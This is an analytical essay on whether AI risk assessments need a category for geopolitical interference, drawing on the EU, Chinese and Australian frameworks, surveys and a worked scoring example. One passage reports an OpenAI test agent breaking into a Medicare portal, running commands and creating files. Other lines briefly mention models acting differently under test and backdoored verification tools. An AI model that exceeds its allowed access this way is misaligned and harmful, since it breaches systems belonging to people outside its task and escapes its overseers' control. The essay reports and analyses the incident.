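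Some effects of rivalry do belong in a separate entry. The 0.038 would not include a cut-off ordered by a government, or a war that started because of an AI race without any AI accident. If the probability of serious harm from a cut-off were 0.01, adding it would correctly raise the total to about 0.048.

### Four hard cases

A government interferes in the strict sense when it orders a supplier to cut off a foreign customer's AI service. General sanctions are a less clear case because they might stop the service only as a side effect. The difference hardly matters to the customer, who needs the same backup in both situations and would also need it if the supplier went bankrupt. The category is therefore more useful for estimating how likely a cut-off is than for preparing for one.

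A harder case is a developer that skips safety tests to beat a foreign rival and then has an accident. No state has acted on another country's AI, so this is interference only in the broad sense, even if the developer's own government told it to hurry. The accident belongs with other accidents, and rivalry counts as a factor if there is evidence that the developer would have run the tests if it had no foreign rival.

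Some people would object to calling this an accident. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that the word suggests an unpredictable event, when in fact the risk was obvious and people did not take it seriously enough. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas calling a problem "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger accepted the point but worried that blaming developers makes people think more careful developers are the whole solution. Shah's point counts against filing the case under geopolitics, since a reckless company could then present its decision as a result of international tension. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing the law's distinctions between intent, known side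 effects, recklessness, negligence and accident. Under these distinctions, a developer that knew skipping the tests was dangerous would be reckless, whoever its rival was.

Censored answers from a locally run model count as strict interference only if the developer's government ordered the developer to influence foreign users. Outsiders might never see such an order, and the answers could be identical with or without one. Evaluators can still measure the censorship by asking the model questions, so it fits well enough under false or misleading information. Proof of an order would matter more to a government choosing suppliers than to someone checking one answer.

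In the remaining case, on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent by asking it to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It found that it could run instructions on the server through the public interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

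OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay in those words and that his government set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the breaches accidental, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian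 inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email.

An American company's system broke into a foreign government's server. Nothing made public suggests that the US government ordered or wanted this, so the breach was not interference in the strict sense. It would be interference in the broad sense only if rivalry or some other condition between states had made it more likely, which the public accounts do not show. It was a failure of control over an AI agent, regardless of the border between the agent and the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor.

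The case does show why officials need a way to record that they do not yet know who was responsible. A government that finds an intruder on its server may not know at first whether the intruder is a spy, a criminal or a badly supervised test. Australia learned the answer from the company itself, but a rival government might not have believed the company's explanation.

The Australian response is also evidence about whether having a category for a risk makes someone responsible for it. Officials treated the breach as a low-impact cyber incident. The country's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email and after someone in a minister's office had asked whether the agency had involved the institute. Officials lacked a rule about whom to tell, but a missing category did not cause the delay, since cyberattacks and loss of control were already standard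 categories in AI safety.

### Whose interests the label serves

Governments and leading AI companies can gain by calling foreign AI a safety risk. A government can present a trade restriction as a safety measure, and a company can encourage customers to distrust a cheaper competitor. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. These models were also undercutting the two companies on price.

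Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London who studies Chinese AI governance, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American companies' calls for a slower pace was "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". However, Loke believed the companies had both safety concerns and commercial anxiety, and von Thun said that many of their views on safety were genuinely held.

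A self-interested warning can still be true, so the charge of self-interest does not refute the category. It does affect who should define the category and how. An assessor could require evidence of a particular act or legal power, publish the reasons, and apply the same questions to every supplier's home country. Under those rules the label would also count against American companies, because customers would have to consider the US government's power to cut off their access. A company that wants the category applied only to China probably wants protection from competition.

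Equal rules do not fully remove the conflict of interest. Governments hold much of the relevant intelligence and can keep quiet about their own conduct. Von Thun points to the EU's AI Act as a way to prevent companies or geopolitical rivalry from determining what counts as safe. The Act's requirements for testing and incident reporting reduce reliance on companies' own judgement, but they are poorly suited to dealing with a foreign government's orders.

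### The effect on cooperation

Adding state conduct to a list of AI dangers could turn technical talks into arguments about blame. American and Chinese officials can exchange testing methods without agreeing on who is at fault in the chip dispute. If the agenda also includes "interference", each side will probably bring complaints about the other.

A Tsinghua University scholar describes a deeper version of this problem in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, arguing that defining AI risk has itself become a contest between states. The United States emphasises existential risks from frontier models, which makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. Europe emphasises ethics, where it has regulatory experience, while China calls AI safety a global public good and objects to a few countries monopolising it. The scholar proposes giving up on a single framework and letting different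 models of governance compete.

This explains well why governments emphasise different risks, but it exaggerates how far risks depend on who describes them. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal whichever country's definition one uses. Competing frameworks would also be a poor basis for an incident channel, because both sides must agree on what to report.

Leaving interference off the list would not keep the dispute out of AI safety either, since China's framework already includes foreign export restrictions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were more optimistic about naming structural dangers. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as cases in which countries, some of them rivals, recognised a shared danger and accepted limits. These cases support discussing rivalry openly, which can be done without accusing either side. They give less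 support to discussing strict interference in the same meetings, because that means accusing a particular state. Governments could keep such accusations for decisions about suppliers and for separate diplomatic talks.

### Three possible designs

A full category would put every geopolitical danger under one heading. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a list of this kind, from a research programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The list places geopolitical disruption beside problems such as reliable performance and the alignment of AI with human goals. Overlap is not a problem there because the list guides research, but adding the probabilities of overlapping categories would count the shared risks twice.

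Supporters of a full category can fairly point out that existing headings overlap too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that its three groups are not mutually exclusive, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many documented risks do not fit neatly into any one category. But geopolitics would overlap with almost every other heading, because rivalry can affect almost every other risk. A geopolitical category is also hard to define precisely enough to measure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has a separate entry for geopolitical risk, in which the hazard is a destabilised geopolitical environment. It states that the event that leads to war "could be triggered by any event", which is too broad for anyone to estimate a sensible probability.

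The alternative is to have no geopolitical category and treat rivalry as a factor that raises other risks. Joseph Carlsmith does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he lists competition among the key risk factors for AI systems that seek power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that race dynamics increase all kinds of risk, so reducing those dynamics should help with all of them.

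This design avoids double-counting for a single factor, but assessors have to be careful when several factors work together. Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.05 if there is both a race and weak regulation, and 0.02 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one would reduce the probability by 0.03. An assessor who attributed 0.03 to each factor would count a total of 0.06, more than the whole risk of 0.05.

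A design that treats geopolitical interference only as a risk factor also has no good place for cases where access to an AI model is cut off. A risk factor can make a listed harm more likely, but a hospital's loss of a working model may not be a listed harm.

A third design keeps a narrow category for interference in the strict sense and treats rivalry as a factor everywhere else. To put a case in this category, an assessor would have to identify a state, an actual or possible act on another country's AI, and a way that act could hurt someone. An export ban that only slowed a rival's economy would not qualify. The designs would classify the hard cases as follows.

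| Case | Full category | Factor only | Narrow category plus factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government orders a supplier to cut off a foreign customer | Geopolitical | No clear entry | Interference |
| A developer skips tests to beat a foreign rival and an accident follows | Geopolitical and accident, with a danger of counting it twice | Accident, with rivalry as a factor | Accident, with rivalry as a factor |
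| A locally run model gives censored answers | Geopolitical and false information, with the same danger | False information | False information, unless evidence shows an order aimed at foreign users |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | Loss of control, though some assessors might add geopolitical because it crossed a border | Loss of control | Loss of control |

The narrow category handles these cases best, but it would still need a rule for theft and tampering. If a state steals a model's weights and uses the model for a cyberattack, the attack already counts as misuse. If a state plants a flaw in a foreign model, the flaw may already count as a security weakness. The assessor should enter each harm once and record the state's role beside it. The narrow category would then contain mostly cut-offs, threats of cut-offs and harmful conditions on supply, making it much smaller than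 the phrase "geopolitical interference" suggests.

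## How to assess geopolitical interference alongside technical risks

A narrow category of interference is useful only if someone can estimate how likely a state is to interfere and how much damage that would do. A government's intentions are much harder to check than a model's answers.

### Why intent is harder to measure than behaviour

An evaluator who sends a model 500 harmful requests and gets 40 harmful answers can estimate the failure rate at about 8%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.4 percentage points. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, and a larger test gives a smaller margin.

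Diplomatic crises can't be rerun as experiments, and a few years without interference are weak evidence that the risk is low. For example, if a hospital has used a hosted foreign model for four years without a cut-off, and the chance of a cut-off is *p* each year, the probability of that record is (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 53%, so by the usual statistical standard, the hospital's experience is compatible with any annual risk from zero to about one in two. The evidence is even weaker if the risk varied from year to year, because the calculation assumes it was constant.

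Assessors therefore have to infer what a state might do, and their conclusions can go out of date within weeks. For example, President Trump's reversal on guardrails took about two months, and the American ban on overseas access to Fable 5 was brief. An agency that rates its suppliers once a year could miss such changes.

Publishing an assessment can also change the risk. A supplier rated badly for foreign ownership may set up a local subsidiary while its foreign owner keeps control. A government that reads how badly a cut-off would harm another country's health service learns how much leverage it has. Model tests have a similar problem, since developers can train on popular benchmarks and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The problem is milder there because evaluators can write new questions and keep them secret, whereas geopolitical assessors have to keep assessing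 the same governments.

In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism", 2025), Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, separates how serious a risk is from how easily people can identify it. Qi associates easily identified risks with technical problems, and hard-to-identify ones with complex interactions and slow, indirect effects. This distinction is a good reason not to give interference a low score merely because there is little evidence of it. Qi also points out that countries perceive the same risk differently, so some are more willing than others to cooperate on it.

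### The pathway model

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin puts geopolitical risk through the same procedure as five others: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, and environmental damage. Chin starts from published scenarios and describes each risk on seven dimensions:

- intent, meaning whether anyone wants the harm;
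- competency, meaning whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing;
- entity, meaning whether humans or AI systems cause it;
- polarity, meaning whether one agent causes it or several do by interacting;
- linearity, meaning whether it follows a simple chain of causes or involves feedback;
- reach, meaning whether it falls on outsiders;
- order, meaning whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

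Chin then traces a path from a *hazard* (a potential source of harm) through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with biological capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The hazard and the event are easy to tell apart because the same capabilities can help medical researchers and may never lead to an attack.

Chin found the geopolitical path, from an AI race to war, harder to assess. The hazard is a destabilised world, which is already undesirable, whereas a capability can be neutral. The event is also hard to specify, because a minor and unexpected incident can escalate. Chin attributes these difficulties mainly to war being a second-order effect of AI. The paper's summary describes none of the other five risks that way.

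Chin also classes geopolitical risk as unintentional, which makes it interference only in the broad sense. The same method works much better for a deliberate cut-off, such as a foreign government ordering the withdrawal of a model that a hospital depends on. The hazard would be the government's legal power over the model, the event would be the order, and the consequence would be delayed treatment. Like a biological capability, the legal power can exist for years without hurting anyone, and the order has a date and an author. The trouble with hazard and event therefore seems to come from rivalry rather than from state conduct in general.

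The method produces a description and a flowchart but doesn't estimate probability or severity. Chin acknowledges this and notes that each flowchart shows only one way a risk could unfold. A ministry could use the result to decide where to intervene, but not whether interference deserves more money than cybersecurity.

### China's grading scheme

SESEC reports that TC260's Framework 2.0 grades a risk as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious, based on the AI system's level of intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. A system that controls trains across a country would presumably get a higher grade than one that recommends films to a few hundred people.

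Sheehan and Singer called the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The framework leaves it to regulators in each sector to adapt it. Within ten days of its release, TC260 was looking for organisations to help write a formal standard.

The committee published a draft of that standard on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, developers and operators would first classify an application by its setting, its task (such as generating content or controlling a machine) and its intelligence. They would then grade it by the probability and severity of the risk, and the overall grade would be the strictest level that applies. China Briefing does not list scale as a separate factor, although scale could still affect severity. Digital Policy Alert's *China* gives 13 September 2027 as the end of the consultation, so the procedure may change.

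Two of the grading's three factors, application and scale, help an assessor estimate how much damage the loss of a model would do. The third, intelligence, matters less, because a government can withdraw a weak model as easily as a strong one. No factor describes the supplier's government, which an assessor of interference also needs to consider. If one Chinese hospital used an American model and another used an equally capable Chinese model for the same job, both would get the same grade, even though TC260 itself lists foreign export restrictions as an AI risk.

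### The EU's cloud sovereignty score

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) focuses on the supplier instead. The Commission wrote it to choose cloud providers for EU institutions. Assessors score each bidder on eight objectives, using its questionnaire answers, supporting documents and public information.

| Objective | Weight | What assessors examine |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Ownership, possible takeovers, and whether the service could survive the loss of a vendor |
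| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Foreign laws that could compel access or restrict use |
| Data and AI | 10% | Control of encryption keys, place of processing, origin of AI models |
| Operational | 15% | Whether European staff could run the service alone and customers could move elsewhere |
| Supply chain | 20% | Origin of hardware and software |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards, open code and independence in high-performance computing |
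| Security and compliance | 10% | Location of security teams and their ability to patch the system alone |
| Environmental | 5% | Energy, materials and emissions |

For each objective, the assessors divide the bidder's points by the maximum and multiply the result by the weight. The eight results add up to a score out of 100.

A total like this can hide a serious weakness. A bidder with no points on the legal objective and full marks on the rest would score 90, beating a bidder with 85% of the points on every objective, even though a foreign government might be able to shut the first bidder down. The Commission therefore also gives each bidder a level for every objective, from SEAL-0 (exclusive foreign control under foreign law) to SEAL-4 (complete EU control with no critical foreign dependency). According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*,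 a bidder's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. The Commission uses the score only to compare bidders that have reached the required minimum level.

The first tender required at least SEAL-2. If a provider at that level lost access to the foreign technology its service relies on, the service would continue but would no longer receive updates or security patches. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity. The distinction applies to AI too, since an open-weight model on a customer's own servers is much like a SEAL-2 service.

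The weights suit this tender better than most other purchases. The Commission gave legal exposure only 10% partly because the procurement already had strong legal safeguards. A hospital that copied the weights without having those safeguards would underrate the danger from foreign law. The Commission also found that SEAL-4 was unrealistic while Europe depended on foreign chips, and that checking the bidders' own declarations took a lot of work, with 43 questions, 19 of which bidders had to answer separately for each technical layer.

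The levels treat all non-EU control alike, so a Swiss supplier and a Chinese one can get the same result. This lets the Commission avoid naming any country as a threat, a step EU member states were afraid to take in the revision of the Cybersecurity Act. The result therefore measures how open a service is to foreign control, not how likely a government is to use that control. On the data and AI objective, SEAL-3 calls for AI designed in the EU. A Chinese open-weight model on a hospital's own servers would apparently not meet that level, although the Chinese government could neither withdraw nor alter the hospital's copy.

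### Australia's checks on foreign control

Australia leaves more to judgement. In July 2024 its Department of Home Affairs directed federal agencies to look for signs of "foreign ownership, control or influence" in the technology they buy and maintain, and to manage and report the risks. The direction covers more than share ownership, since a supplier owned entirely by private investors can still depend on a foreign government for licences, loans or most of its sales.

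An agency first examines a supplier's owners, managers, legal obligations and access to the agency's systems. It considers what a foreign government could do through that supplier and then accepts the risk, reduces it or buys elsewhere. Because there is no common numerical score, an agency can treat a translation tool differently from software that controls a power station, but two agencies can reach different conclusions about the same company. Ownership is much easier to find in public records than influence, so an agency without access to intelligence will tend to focus on ownership.

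The government overrode these separate judgements in February 2025, when Home Affairs ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. The order cited an unacceptable security risk but gave no score or detailed evidence. A central ban gives every agency the same protection, but outsiders cannot tell from this one whether officials were mainly worried about data going to China, technical flaws or something in classified reports. Someone who runs the model locally would need to respond differently to each.

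### Expert surveys

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* compares geopolitical and AI risks in one survey, in which more than 1,300 experts rated the severity of 33 risks over the next two and ten years. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and trade restrictions, ranked first over two years, while adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th. Over ten years, AI rose to fifth. A government could therefore use the survey to justify giving AI low or high priority, depending on which time horizon it chose.

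A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for probabilities instead. The median AI specialist gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median specialist in nuclear risk gave nuclear weapons an 8% chance. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, the medians were about 2% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons. Which risk ranked higher therefore depended on the group, and months of forecasting and exchanging arguments did little to bring the groups' estimates closer.

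Neither exercise covered interference with AI in the strict sense. The late 2025 Delphi survey of AI risk specialists came closer by covering competitive dynamics, but people who know how AI fails are not necessarily good at predicting what governments will do.

Forecasting questions are more useful when they name the act, the country and the deadline. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability that the US government will order an American company to suspend AI services to a public body in the EU before the end of 2027. Such questions have definite answers, so forecasters can build up a record of accuracy. But that record grows slowly when the events are rare, and a question about secret orders to alter a model might never be settled.

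### Scenario exercises and switch-off drills

In a scenario exercise, people play governments and companies and respond to events that the organisers introduce. One of the longest-running examples is *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The facilitators saw races destabilise relations between players, agreements come under strain, and poor cybersecurity change the course of the game.

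These exercises are better at finding gaps than at estimating probabilities. If 30 of 43 games contained an act of sabotage, this would not mean that the real probability of sabotage is 70%, because the organisers choose the rules and the available moves, and players don't risk losing a real election or war. But a game can reveal, for example, that nobody in a government has the authority to restore a suspended service.

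Organisations can test their exposure more directly by switching a model off. A hospital could disconnect its referral system for an afternoon, under supervision, and record how long staff take to sort the referrals by hand. Repeating the drill with fewer staff, or for a whole day, would show when patients start to wait dangerously long. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier and to test those plans.

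A drill lets staff measure part of the interference estimate and repeat the measurement, and the result is just as useful if the supplier goes bankrupt. It gives no information about a foreign government's intentions, and it will not reveal an altered model, because such a model would keep working.

### A worked comparison of two models

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between a closed American model that the supplier hosts and a Chinese open-weight model that the group would run itself. Its assessors give each model two scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The technical score covers errors and weak security. The interference score combines the power a foreign state has over the supplier or model with the harm the group would suffer if the state used that power.

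The American model scores 3 for technical risk and 7 for interference. The Chinese model scores 6 and 4. If *w* is the weight on technical risk, the totals are:

American model: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

Chinese model: 6*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 2*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.5. Below that, the American model looks riskier, and above it the Chinese model does.

| Weight on technical risk | American model | Chinese model | Riskier by total |
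|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 4.6 | American |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 5.4 | Chinese |

The right weight depends on how many wrong referrals the hospital would accept to reduce the danger of a cut-off, and on how far its government trusts Washington and Beijing. Testing the two models can't determine it. Someone who publishes only the totals has made this political choice for the reader, even if they used equal weights, which look neutral.

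Other ways of combining the scores also favour one side or the other. If the assessors use only the worse score, just as TC260's draft standard uses the strictest level, the American model is riskier by 7 to 6. If they multiply the scores, the Chinese model is riskier by 24 to 21.

The ranking becomes even less stable when assessors account for their uncertainty. Suppose the American model's interference score could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 9. The ranking then reverses when the technical weight passes 0.25 if the score is 5, or 0.625 if it is 9. With equal weights, the American total ranges from 4 to 6, while the Chinese total stays at 5. Reporting only 5.0 for each model would imply a precise tie, when the evidence supports no ranking.

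A two-part profile lists the scores separately, with the assessors' confidence in each. Like the scores, the profile below is invented.

| | Closed American model, hosted by supplier | Chinese open-weight model, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | 3, likely range 2 to 4 | 6, likely range 5 to 7 |
| Confidence | High, after repeated tests on the hospital's own referrals | High, after the same tests |
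| Interference | 7, likely range 5 to 9 | 4, likely range 2 to 7 |
| Confidence | Low, because the estimate depends on future US policy | Low, because tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour |
| Acts that matter most | Withdrawal, secret alteration, access to patient data | A flaw planted before release, an end to new versions |
| What would reduce the risk | A second model ready for use, trained staff, encryption where possible | Better filters, limits on the model's access to other systems |
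| Review after | A change in sanctions law or the supplier's terms | A new version or the discovery of a serious flaw |

The confidence rating should be separate from the probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which American intelligence analysts follow, distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement. An analyst might judge a cut-off unlikely on either good or poor evidence, and the hospital may want a backup only if the evidence is poor.

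Using the profile, a hospital that can easily return to sorting referrals by hand might choose the American model for its accuracy. One with no spare staff might accept more technical work to run the Chinese model locally, or reject both. Either hospital could also set a maximum for each score, as the Commission sets a minimum level for each sovereignty objective. The maximum is still a political choice, but readers can see and dispute it.

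To avoid double counting, the assessors should record the Chinese model's weak resistance to hijacking only as a technical risk. They should count a suspected deliberate flaw as interference only to the extent that it adds danger beyond what the tests measured.

### Who can assess credibly

Many of the organisations best able to fill in such a profile belong to governments with an interest in the result. CAISI, for example, belongs to the same US department that administers export controls on chips. Framework 2.0 came from bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, as Sheehan and Singer explain, and its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from both countries, but Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States.

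Government ownership does less harm to the technical half of the profile, at least for open-weight models, because outsiders can repeat a published test and expose a false result. The interference half often depends on intelligence that no government will publish, so an official evaluator can exaggerate a rival's power or leave out its own government's with little fear of correction.

Governments already work together to score the risk from other countries. At the OECD, experts from export credit agencies classify countries from 0 to 7 by the risk that they will be unable or unwilling to let foreign debts be paid. The experts start with a statistical model and adjust its results for political and other factors. This gives members a common basis for pricing export credit. But the OECD does not classify its own high-income members, so the main countries behind the system are largely exempt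 from it. An interference rating with the same exemption would lack credibility in Beijing, and probably in much of Africa and Asia.

A country without a frontier developer, such as Singapore, which has people who can test models, might be a better judge but would still face the consequences of giving a bad rating. If the larger EU countries feared Chinese retaliation for designating China, a smaller country that depends on both Chinese trade and American cloud services has more reason to be careful. Universities and charities are freer to criticise governments, but they depend on grants and usually lack access to government intelligence.

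No single organisation solves the problem, so dividing the work makes sense. Technical evaluators could test the models under a published procedure without assigning an interference score. A separate group could examine laws, ownership and past acts in every supplier's home country, and publish any dissenting opinions. The buyer would then decide how to weigh the two assessments. A government with secret evidence could add its judgement under its own name, so readers would know which part they had to take on trust.

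### Assessments that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined whether rivals could do some of the technical work together. They identified four risks of cooperation: it could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They considered these risks in four areas of research and judged verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

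Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The parties can agree in advance on what to confirm, so they may not need to reveal anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre may still notice how its security works, and a partner could hide a backdoor in a verification tool to fake compliance. Developing the tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make backdoors harder to hide.

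Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record existing knowledge in an agreed form, so the parties don't need to access each other's models or share secrets. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards that suit themselves.

Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, has too many possible uses to be safe by default. A partner could tamper with it or use it to build something dangerous. Evaluations can be sensitive because testers draw out a model's full abilities to find the worst it can do, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Tests for cyberattacks or weapons can also reveal what a government knows about its own weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues saw fewer problems with cooperation on tests for false or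 biased content, and on the basic science of evaluation.

These are judgements about relative difficulty, and Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of each area. All 22 gave affiliations in Europe or North America, so Chinese researchers might rank the areas differently. The ranking still helps to judge the proposals for the US-China dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion of agreeing on which incidents to report falls under protocols. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models falls under evaluations, where the two sides would have to choose the tests more carefully.

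Rivals have also found subjects they can discuss without judging each other. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) held talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution and, separately, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. One of the main subjects was the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups, which the Chinese and US governments both have reason to prevent.

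None of the four research areas includes estimating another government's intentions, which each side would probably keep doing alone. Verification could make those estimates matter less. If a supplier could prove that the model answering a hospital's requests was the exact version independent testers had examined, the hospital would have less need to guess whether a foreign government had ordered a secret change. The proof would not cover a flaw already present in the tested version, or stop a government from ordering the supplier to switch off the service.
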